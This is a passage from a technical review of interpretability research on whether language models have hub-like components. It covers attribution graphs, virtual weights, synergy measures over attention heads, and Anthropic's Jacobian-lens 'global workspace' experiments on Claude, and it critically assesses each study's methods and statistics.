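Mao and colleagues then copied the activations of the top ten hub features from one prompt into another. This changed the model's top prediction in 110 of 200 cases when both prompts used the same operation, and in 185 of 200 when the activations were copied from a Read prompt into a Write prompt. Copying other features from the same layers changed nothing. But the model never switched to the source prompt's answer. Mao and colleagues conclude that the hub carries a state that ties the output to the context, and that it does not carry the answer. The copied activations may also have simply disrupted an important part of the computation. The comparison with other features does not rule this out, because those features may have mattered too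 little for copying them to disrupt anything.

This is the best candidate in the attribution-graph literature for a hub shared across tasks, but it is far from being a connective core. Write and Read must both produce a word that depends on the supplied text, whereas Manage chooses among four fixed labels, so the hub may perform one step that only Write and Read need. It is also near the end of a 36-layer model, so few later layers could use its output. In both respects it resembles the mover heads in GPT-2.

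The output being explained also affects which features look central. An ordinary attribution graph explains the next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) instead builds graphs that explain the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the model's activations. Across prompts, these graphs shared a core set of features, while the peripheral features varied.

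For each prompt, Palit and colleagues compared the probe's graph with the ordinary one. The table gives their results for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B.

| Features ablated | Probe score | Next tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% |
| Only in the next-token graph | 101.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% |

Searching only next-token graphs would have missed the features in the second row, which the model evidently uses to represent toxicity. The features that appear in both graphs affect two kinds of result, so they are better hub candidates than features that appear in only one. However, ablating them changed the next token less often than ablating the features specific to that token.

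### Connections that do not depend on the prompt

Another approach is to calculate the connections between features from the weights alone. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight as

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The virtual weight between two features measures how well the source feature's output, at all the layers between them, matches what the target feature reads. Virtual weights are the same for every prompt, so counting a feature's strong ones would, in principle, identify hubs for the whole model.

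Many strong virtual weights are meaningless in practice, because millions of features share the residual stream and two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives an example in which the tokens with the strongest connections to a feature included "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which reflected what the feature did. But two of the strongest links between features in the same example also appeared in the attribution graph for a specific prompt.

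To filter out the spurious connections, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

With this correction, many more of the strongest connections make sense. But the correction also boosts all the connections of a feature that is always active, because that feature is active whenever any given target is. Features like the one for grading biases, which is active in every chat, could look like hubs for this reason alone. Both formulas also leave out connections that run through attention heads.

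The approach has worked best in narrow domains. Among features active on simple addition problems, most virtual weights had a clear arithmetic meaning. Features for "harmful requests" in Claude 3.5 Haiku also received input from many other features, all of them for specific kinds of harm. Lindsey and colleagues think that the model formed this general concept during fine-tuning by combining concepts it had learned earlier.

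### Using the shape of a graph to detect errors

Graphs of different prompts can be compared by shape even if they share no features. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used this approach to detect mistakes in written reasoning. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step and built a graph for each step, using per-layer transcoders. They reduced each pruned graph to a fixed list of statistics, including its density, its nodes' degree and betweenness, and the strength and depth of its active features. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong.

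The main score is the AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Graph statistics | Best other method | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% |
| School maths problems | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% |

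The shape of the graph contains more information about errors than the model's confidence or a simple probe does. The last column shows that the method is still far from practical on two of the three tasks. The scores also come from the whole list of statistics, so they don't show how much degree and betweenness contributed.

The graph statistics used by the classifier do not identify recurring hubs. A statistic such as the average degree is the same whichever features have the connections, so two graphs with completely different hubs can give the classifier the same input. The patterns that signalled errors also differed greatly between the three tasks. Zhao and colleagues corrected some faulty steps by changing individual features, but they chose those features to repair mistakes and did not test whether the features were central across tasks.

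Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, studied questions that a model answers from retrieved documents. For each of three sets of questions, they compared the attribution graphs of 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from Llama-3 8B Instruct. They combined the features at each token position and layer into one node and calculated six measures of each graph's shape.

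Attribution graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections per node, while wrong answers depended more on a single node, as measured by the highest PageRank in the graph. PageRank gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes point to it. The scores in a graph add up to 1, so the highest one tends to be larger in a smaller graph, and some of the difference could come from graph size.

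One of the six measures directly concerns integration, but Guo and colleagues interpret it inconsistently. They define a "branch" as two nodes that point to the same third node, so a branch gathers information. They report that correct answers have more branches, but interpret this as a sign that nodes distribute information to several targets. By their definition, the result suggests more gathering when the model answers correctly.

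Their dominant nodes can't be matched across prompts, because each node is a position in one particular text. It is also unclear whether dominance is generally a bad sign. Palit and colleagues found that influence was more concentrated in a few features at the layers where their probes were most accurate. The two results don't strictly conflict, since they concern different kinds of node and different outputs, but they make it hard to say whether a healthy computation has a dominant hub.

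### Small wiring patterns

Biologists also describe networks by their motifs, small wiring patterns that occur more often than chance would predict. Lindsey and colleagues often saw one such motif, the feedforward loop, in which one node affects another both directly and through a third. "Texas", "say Austin" and the answer "Austin" form this loop. The Oakland graph contains the same loop with different features, so finding the same motif in two graphs is not evidence that the prompts share a hub.

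The only large count of motifs covers 99 public attribution graphs and comes from a weak source, a forum post that the forum rejected as reliant on a language model. The post reports that feedforward loops are far more common than in randomly rewired graphs, and that cycles are strongly depleted. However, it describes the random graphs as built so that information could only flow forward. In that case neither the real graphs nor the random ones could contain a cycle, so cycles could not be depleted. Either the description or the calculation is wrong, and the result for feedforward loops depends on the same comparison.

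### Mapping almost every feature in a layer

Attribution graphs show only the features that matter for one output. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, instead tested nearly every feature in one layer of Geneformer, a transformer that reads the activity of genes in a cell, with each gene as a token. Kendiukhov used a sparse autoencoder to find features at layer 5, ablated all 4,065 that were active often enough, and measured the effect on features in layers 6, 11 and 17. Kendiukhov drew an edge between two features when ablating the first changed the second by more than half a standard deviation, in a mostly consistent direction. These edges include effects that pass through other features, unlike the edges in an attribution graph.

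The map has 1,393,850 edges. Features have an average of 343 edges and a median of 284. The most connected feature, which is associated with reducing gene expression, has 2,138. Seventy-two features have more than 1,000 edges. Kendiukhov calls this distribution heavy-tailed and suggests that the 72 hubs are bottlenecks through which information must flow.

The published figures don't support either description. A distribution is usually called heavy-tailed if extreme values are more common than in an exponential distribution. An exponential distribution with a mean of 343 would give about 220 features with more than 1,000 edges, three times as many as the map has, and its largest value would typically be around 3,050. The real distribution is skewed, but its tail is thinner than the exponential's. The most connected feature has only about six times as many edges as the average one, and the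 72 hubs together have 6 or 7% of all edges.

The bottleneck idea also fits poorly with Kendiukhov's other results. Ablating three related features together produced only about 59% of the sum of their separate effects. Related features therefore influence many of the same targets in similar ways, and a feature with 2,000 edges may not be the only route to any of its targets.

An earlier study had traced only 30 features from this layer, chosen because they matched known biological functions. The comparison with the full map shows how much the design of a study affects the apparent number of connections:

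| | Selective tracing | Exhaustive tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Features ablated | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Total edges | 52,116 | 1,393,850 |
| Average edges per feature | 1,737 | 343 |
| Average per later layer | 145 | 114 |

The selected features seem to have five times as many connections as the average feature. Dividing by the number of later layers removes most of that gap. The remaining gap could reflect the selection, the different layers, or the noisier estimates from only 20 cells.

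The earlier method could only choose features with a known biological function, so it missed eight of the 20 busiest features in the full map. But features without a known function are no more common among these hubs (40%) than among all features (46%).

Because the map starts from a single layer, it counts only outgoing connections and can't show whether its hubs also gather information. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), which used selective tracing, reports connections in both directions. The features with the most outgoing connections were in early layers, including one in the first layer that affected 8,028 later features. Features in layer 16, near the end, received input from as many as 93 of the 120 features tested. A hub in Shanahan's sense would have to both distribute and gather information, but these two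 roles were most prominent at opposite ends of the model.

The full map also used only one cell line. It averages over more inputs than an attribution graph does, but it doesn't show whether the same 72 features would have the most connections in another cell type.

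## The synergistic core in the middle layers

Counting a component's connections can show that it receives information from many sources and affects many targets, but not that it combines what it receives. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this combining in language models with a method from neuroscience. Their paper, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, reports a core of heads in the middle layers that integrate information. They define integration statistically, so the result depends on how well that definition fits what heads do.

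### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Suppose every variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both copies of $Y$, either one determines $Y$, and they carry one bit of redundant information. If only $X_1$ is a copy and $X_2$ is unrelated, the bit is unique to $X_1$. Synergy appears when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and $Y$ is their exclusive-or, meaning that $Y$ is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Knowing either source alone leaves $Y$ at even odds, but together they determine it.

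Ordinary mutual information gives three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a definition for one of them. According to Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used minimum mutual information, which sets redundancy to whatever the less informative source carries:

$$\text{Red} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}$$

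Rosas is also an author of the original study.

The term "synergistic core" comes from brain research. *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) found that redundancy between brain regions is mostly associated with sensory and motor processing, while synergy supports complex cognition across higher-order networks. Human brains also use synergy more than those of other primates.

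### How the heads are ranked

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked the heads of each model in four steps:

1. They gave the model 60 prompts in six categories, ranging from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another, and recorded 100 generated tokens.
2. At each token, they reduced every head's output vector to a single number, its length.
3. For each pair of heads, they measured how well the two sizes at one token predict the two sizes at the next. They split this information with integrated information decomposition, an extension of the method above to two targets. Each of the four kinds of information can turn into any of the four at the next token, which gives 16 terms. They kept the synergy that remains synergy and the redundancy that remains redundancy.
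4. They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its partners, ranked the heads on both, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank.

In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, synergy peaks in the middle layers, while redundancy dominates the early and late ones. The finding is the location of the top-ranked heads, since any such ranking puts some heads at the top. DeepSeek V2 Lite shows the same pattern when the analysis uses experts, the alternative MLP blocks of a mixture-of-experts model, instead of heads. The pattern is absent in randomly initialised networks and early in the training of Pythia-1B, so models must learn it.

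Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same measure to models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families as they solved school maths problems. Synergy was again strongest away from the outermost layers, but the peak was less regular. It came fairly early in Qwen3-4B and was broad and noisy in Gemma 3 12B. In Llama 3.1 8B, synergistic and redundant heads alternated across the intermediate layers. They recorded each model on only ten problems, which may account for some of the noise.

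Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also treated the pairwise scores as two networks, one with synergy as the strength of each link and one with redundancy. They compared the networks on two standard measures. Global efficiency is high when short paths connect most pairs of nodes:

$$E = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes and $d_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest path between two of them, with stronger links counting as shorter. Modularity is high when the network divides into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them:

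$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Big(A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\Big)\,\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

In this formula, $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between nodes $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of node $i$'s links, $m$ is the total strength of all links in the network, and $\delta$ is 1 if the two nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The synergy network had higher efficiency and the redundancy network had higher modularity, as in the human brain.

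This resembles Shanahan's connective core, whose hubs put any two processes within a few steps of each other. But a link in the synergy network means only that two heads' sizes jointly predict their next sizes, so a short path through such links is not a route that a signal travels along.

### What happens when the synergistic heads are disturbed

Three kinds of intervention tested whether the synergistic heads matter. In the first, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads one after another, either starting with the most synergistic or in random order. They measured the change in the model's predictions over an answer of $T$ tokens as

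$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t \,\Vert\, p'_t\big)$$

where $p_t$ and $p'_t$ are the intact and ablated models' probabilities for the next token, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Both models continue the intact model's text, so an early difference doesn't snowball. Removing synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than removing heads at random. This measure works for prompts with no right answer, but it counts a harmless change of wording as well as a mistake.

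The second experiment measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when noise was added to the most synergistic 25% of heads. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed heads from Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on school maths fell most when they started with the synergistic heads, less when they started with random heads, and least when they started with the redundant ones.

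The third experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, while updating only the synergistic heads, only the redundant heads or a random subset. Training the synergistic heads gave better average results than training random ones, by about 1.4 times the typical spread between runs (a measure called Hedges' g). Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, showed no such difference.

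The effect size (g) for the reinforcement learning result is large but uncertain. With five runs per group, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for g of roughly 0 to 2.8. If accuracy varies little between runs, even a small gain can produce a large g. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also reported the best of six checkpoints from each run, scored on the same benchmark, which could favour whichever group's accuracy fluctuates most.

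They interpret the contrast between the two kinds of training as a sign that synergy supports generalisation, but it may have a more ordinary explanation. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) found that both methods change query and key weights the most, but that supervised fine-tuning makes larger changes overall and affects the middle-layer MLP blocks more. An experiment that updates only attention heads may therefore leave out much of what supervised fine-tuning normally changes.

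### Synergy between heads that do not interact

The score can be high even for two independent heads. Suppose each head's size carries one bit about its own next size and none about the other's. Together, the two sizes carry two bits about the next pair of sizes, and each alone carries one. Under minimum mutual information, redundancy is the smaller of the two individual amounts, which here is one bit. That leaves no unique information, so the remaining bit is counted as synergy.

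The effect is larger in the full method. Applying the equations that Zhang and colleagues give for integrated information decomposition, two independent heads have a persistent synergy of

$$2\min(a_1,a_2)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the amounts of information that each head's size carries about its own next value. In the example, that is two bits of synergy and no persistent redundancy, with negative terms elsewhere keeping the total correct. This calculation is this reference's own. It means that a head could rank as highly synergistic because its size changes predictably and independently of the other heads.

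Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that minimum mutual information may be unsuitable outside the Gaussian case and describe it as an upper bound on redundancy. Because the total is fixed, overestimating redundancy in the basic decomposition means overestimating synergy by the same amount.

The same effect could produce the difference between the two networks. If synergy mostly reflects how predictable each head is on its own, all the predictable heads will have strong links to each other, forming an efficient network with few modules. Redundancy requires sizes that rise and fall together, so heads that respond to the same kinds of token would form modules. A simple control would pair one head's sizes on one prompt with another head's sizes on a different prompt, because any synergy that remained could not come from interaction between the heads.

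Even if the statistical synergy between heads is genuine, the heads may not be communicating. A head's output at one token can directly affect only later layers, at that token and the ones after it. Two heads in the same layer therefore can't influence the size of their own or each other's output at the next token, except through the token the model chooses. The sizes of their outputs may still predict each other because both heads respond to the same text.

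Size also omits most of the information in a head's output. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, for example, encode which name to avoid in the position of their output along a line, and outputs at opposite ends of that line can have the same size. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that size is a simplification. They also measure it before the head's output matrix transforms the vector and writes it to the residual stream, so a large value does not guarantee a large contribution.

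The method is also limited to examining pairs, as both Zhang and colleagues and Riedl and Rosas point out. If a result depends on whether an odd number of three inputs are on, knowing any two of them doesn't help predict it. A hub that combines many sources could easily depend on such interactions.

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) examines groups of three heads and reports redundancy in every group, but the sample may have been too small. Nearly every pair of heads in the first layer of BERT, an older language model, has a score of about 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of the number of examples (500). The formula gives this value whenever each head produces a different output for every example, whether or not the heads are related.

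### Whether the layer explains the damage

The ablation and training results show that the heads selected by the synergy score matter more than random heads, whether or not the score is a good measure of integration. But those heads are concentrated in the middle layers, which may be important for other reasons.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe their controls as a random ordering of heads and a random subset of the model, and do not mention matching them by layer. Zhang and colleagues excluded only the first and last layers from their ablations. Neither comparison can separate the effect of synergy from the effect of being in the middle layers.

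Other work makes it plausible that a layer's depth matters. Zhang and colleagues found that skipping entire layers tended to disturb later computation most when the skipped layers were in the middle. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on two sets of maths problems drops sharply when one of a few critical layers is zeroed. These were layer 23 in the Qwen models tested and layers 15 and 18 in the Llama models, and they were the same before and after further training.

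The training result has a similar alternative explanation. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning reorganised the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B most, especially around layer 12, and left the early and late layers comparatively stable. If reinforcement learning mainly works by changing the middle layers, training any heads there should beat training heads chosen from the whole model.

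Comparing the most and least synergistic heads within each layer would separate the two explanations. Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model for a similar test because its synergistic and redundant heads alternate across neighbouring layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a different method and also places its workspace in a middle band of layers, but agreement about depth is weak evidence that the two methods identify the same heads.

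The similarity to the brain doesn't settle the question either. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) compared heads in 17 models with recordings of human brain activity during the same pattern-completion task. Removing the most brain-like heads lowered accuracy by at most 12.8 percentage points more than removing random heads. Removing heads chosen for their causal effect on the answer lowered it by up to 42.6 points more than removing random ones, with only about half as many heads removed. The study compared patterns of activity, not synergy, but it shows that resemblance to the brain is a poor guide to how much a head matters.

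### Whether circuits share these heads

No published study appears to have compared the synergistic heads with the components that circuits for different tasks share. The overlap may be limited, because most of the shared core that Li and Subramani found in Llama-3.2-3B consists of MLP blocks, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues left out of their analysis of that model family. The three shared heads are in layers 4, 9 and 15 of a 28-layer model, so only the last is near the middle.

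The closest comparison concerns a single circuit. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, measured synergy by intervention in ten heads from GPT-2 Small's circuit for naming the recipient. They argue that observing a system cannot separate synergy from redundancy, so they tested all 1,024 combinations of intact and ablated heads. If $L(C)$ is the model's loss when only the heads in $C$ are intact, restoring head $j$ as well lowers the loss by $g_j(C) = L(C) - L(C\cup\{j\})$. The interaction between heads $i$ and $j$ is the difference that head $i$ makes to this gain:

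$$\Delta_{ij}(C) = g_j(C\cup\{i\}) - g_j(C)$$

A positive value indicates synergy, meaning that restoring both heads helps more than the sum of the gains from restoring each separately. A negative value indicates redundancy. The table gives the average for each combination of roles.

| Roles of the two heads | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 |
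| Two movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Most of these values fit the known circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads both detect the repeated name, so either can replace the other. Inhibition heads depend on that signal, so they are synergistic with the heads that supply it. The two movers are harder to interpret because each score is the largest value over 256 combinations of the other heads, so a pair can score high on both measures. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs with the same role as mainly redundant, but their own averages for movers and inhibition heads show more synergy.

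Synergy in this causal sense doesn't identify a hub. Two consecutive steps of one narrow procedure are synergistic because the second depends on the first. A head that many tasks share can also be mostly redundant. Head 9.6, one of GPT-2 Small's main movers, has a redundancy of 1.368 and a synergy of only 0.038. However, another mover, head 10.0, has the reverse pattern, with a redundancy of 0.010 and a synergy of 1.018.

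Function-vector heads, which write a representation of the task that later layers can use, would be a better group to compare with the synergistic core. Removing them did the most damage in the experiments by Pinier and colleagues. Ranking the heads of the same model by synergy score and by causal tests would show whether the score finds anything that the tests miss.

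## Attention heads that broadcast reportable concepts in Claude

The synergy score starts from components and measures how their activity combines. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic started instead from the information that components exchange. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for representations that Claude could put into words, then asked which parts of the model read, write and relay them. They conclude that these representations act as a "broadcast hub". No other study has argued so directly that a language model has something like Shanahan's connective core. They ran most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked the key results on two other Claude models.

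Anthropic invited outside experts Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they found the overall case impressive, though several were less sure about the hub.

### The Jacobian lens

A small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at every later one. If the change is small enough, its effect is roughly linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over token positions and 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

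$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final-layer stream at the same or a later position. The model converts its final stream into a score for every token with a matrix $W_U$. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) applies that matrix to an earlier layer, after $J_\ell$ has translated it:

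$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranking of the tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. At each layer $\ell$, each token has a direction called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row of $W_U J_\ell$.

Averaging across texts removes effects specific to one prompt. For example, a "spider" direction raises the score of "8" in a question about legs but not in most texts, so averaging leaves the direction's general tendency to make the model say "spider".

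With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the stream's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

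### The J-space and its limits

Claude's vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so one could probably build any activation from enough J-lens vectors. The J-space therefore includes only sparse combinations, which are activations made by adding positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25.

It behaves like a workspace only in the middle of the model, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers just show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack reportable content or the lens fails to read it.

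About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once within the band. The number of separate ideas is smaller, because several vectors often describe the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point, and only one or two in a single layer.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations but has a large effect on its answers. Gurnee and colleagues split Claude's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which held 6 or 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They asked Claude to think of an item in a category and name it, then swapped in a different item using one part or the other, at equal strength. The new item reached the top five candidate answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part and in 5% when they swapped the remainder.

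Many tasks hardly need the J-space. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for likely next tokens, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero when done across enough layers. The removal barely affected sentiment classification or MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Half of the six tasks that Li and Subramani compared were also multiple-choice, so their circuits may reveal little about a workspace even if the model has one.

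### One edit, several answers

In the most direct test of broadcasting, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude for the capital, language and continent of France, replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction each time. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, takes this as evidence that the questions share one representation of the country, since with separate copies a single edit could have changed at most one answer.

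The full experiment covered four kinds of subject and sixteen questions. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the lens misses.

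In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space after Claude read a passage in Spanish. Claude then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So the model represents the passage's language in at least two forms, and only some computations use the reportable one.

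### Amplification by MLP blocks

These experiments show that several computations can use one representation. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of broadcasting in the model's weights, starting with the MLP blocks. They fed a single direction $v$ from layer $\ell$ into the next block and compared the size of the output with the typical output for random directions $u$:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\rVert}{\mathrm{median}_u\,\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(u)\rVert}$$

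For J-lens vectors, the gain was close to 1 in early layers, rose to about 10 in the workspace band and fell again near the end. The directions that individual neurons in the preceding layer write to had a gain of about 1 throughout. They are a stricter comparison than random directions, because the model certainly uses them and may not use random ones.

In a further check using sparse autoencoder features, MLP blocks most amplified the features that the J-lens linked to a few specific words, and hardly amplified the least word-like half. In the early part of the band, the most word-like features had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses.

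Feeding a single direction into an MLP block is artificial because real activations contain many directions at once and the block is nonlinear. Analyzing individual neurons avoids this problem. Gurnee and colleagues divided features into six equal groups by how word-like they were and found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. If the matches were spread evenly, each group would account for about 17% of them. The most word-like group accounted for up to 42%, and the least word-like for 6%.

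Neurons' output weights showed the same preference, but at a different depth. Neurons read from word-like directions most often early in the band and wrote to them most often late in the band. This order weakens the case for a hub, which should gather information before distributing it, because late layers can't write back to early ones. It doesn't rule out a hub, since neurons read and write along these directions throughout the band.

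Anthropic's summary gives a larger figure: in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones. This probably comes from an analysis that counted only connections above a threshold that random directions exceed 0.1% of the time. Such a count magnifies modest differences. If connection strengths follow a bell curve, doubling their spread raises the share above the threshold from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase.

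### Finding the broadcast heads

Broadcasting from one token to another depends on attention heads. For each head, Gurnee and colleagues measured two properties of the combined matrix $W_{OV}$, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given vector.

One was gain, the average size of $W_{OV}v$ for J-lens vectors relative to random directions. The other was whether the head copies faithfully. If it reads the "spider" direction, its output should resemble "spider" more than any other word. For each word $i$, they ranked all the words by their similarity to the output and noted the position $r_i$ of the correct one:

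$$\text{label preservation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A head that copies perfectly scores 1. The researchers compared each head's score with its score on random directions, so that a head that copies everything would get no credit. They then ranked the heads in the workspace band on both measures, kept each head's worse rank, and called the top 1% by that rank broadcast heads.

Any ranking has a top 1%, so the selection needs controls. Gurnee and colleagues repeated it for five other sets of directions, choosing the best heads for each set. These were the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which preserves the angles between them but changes their directions in the residual stream, along with neuron outputs and three groups of autoencoder features. The heads selected for the original J-lens vectors did clearly better on both measures than those selected for any other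 set. Among the three feature groups, the most word-like had the best heads.

The copying test resembles the one Wang, Variengien and colleagues used on GPT-2 Small's mover heads. But the broadcast heads are mostly in the first half of the workspace band, well before the output. They may be more like function-vector heads, which also carry word-like information at similar depths, as Gurnee and colleagues note.

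Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, call the evidence from these heads inconclusive because each head might relay only a fragment of the J-space, or relay it imprecisely. The measures average over many words, so they don't rule this out. Fragments are plausible because the heads cluster where the J-lens vectors occupy the fewest dimensions, which lets a single head carry a larger share of them. Several heads that each relay a part could still broadcast the whole J-space between them, but the averages don't show whether they do.

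### Removing the broadcast heads

Gurnee and colleagues then set the broadcast heads' outputs to zero at every token. For comparison, they did the same to five random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the broadcast set.

| Measure | Without broadcast heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens words that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
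| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Injected concepts that Claude reports (54% when intact) | 9% | Slightly above 54% |

For the last row, the researchers added a concept's J-lens vector while Claude was reading a message about implanted thoughts, and later asked Claude what it had detected. Removing the broadcast heads eliminated five-sixths of the correct reports. It also reduced experiential language, such as descriptions of feelings, about a third as much as removing the J-space itself did.

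Matching the random heads by layer makes this experiment stronger than the ablations of synergistic heads, which may only have shown that middle layers matter. The controls could still have been stricter. Gurnee and colleagues matched their random heads only by number and layer, while Pandey also matched the size of the heads' output weights. Gurnee and colleagues did divide each head's gain by its gain on random directions, which makes it less likely that they selected heads merely for being large.

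The first row also partly follows from how the heads were chosen, because removing a head that copies J-lens directions well should change what the lens shows. The injected concepts are a better test because they involve the model's behaviour, but the task is close to plain copying, since a concept enters at one point in the text and Claude has to name it at another. The result shows that the heads carry reportable information between tokens, but not that many different computations depend on them. Repeating the France and China experiment without these heads would be a good way to test whether they do.

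### Shared directions and shared components

Studies of circuit overlap test whether the same components appear in the circuits for different tasks, while Gurnee and colleagues test whether different components use the same directions. Either kind of sharing could occur without the other. Two tasks might use entirely different heads that all read the "France" direction, or the same head might write unrelated directions in each task, as some of Pandey's heads did.

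The study did not choose the broadcast heads because they recurred in circuits, and it did not extract circuits for a set of tasks to check whether these heads were in them. The heads could be missing from the circuits for addition or multiple-choice questions and still be important when Claude has to carry an intermediate result across a text. They could also be common in circuits only because many tasks involve copying a word.

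This makes the evidence uneven on the three tests for a hub. For recurrence, the same directions are used in answering several questions about one subject, but nobody has shown that the same heads are. For necessity, the heads matter a lot for reporting an injected concept and little for ordinary prediction. The study goes further on integration than any of the circuit comparisons, because unusually many components read from and write to the J-lens vectors, whose content changes with the task. However, much of that evidence concerns the directions rather than the heads. The heads relay information, which doesn't show that they combine it.

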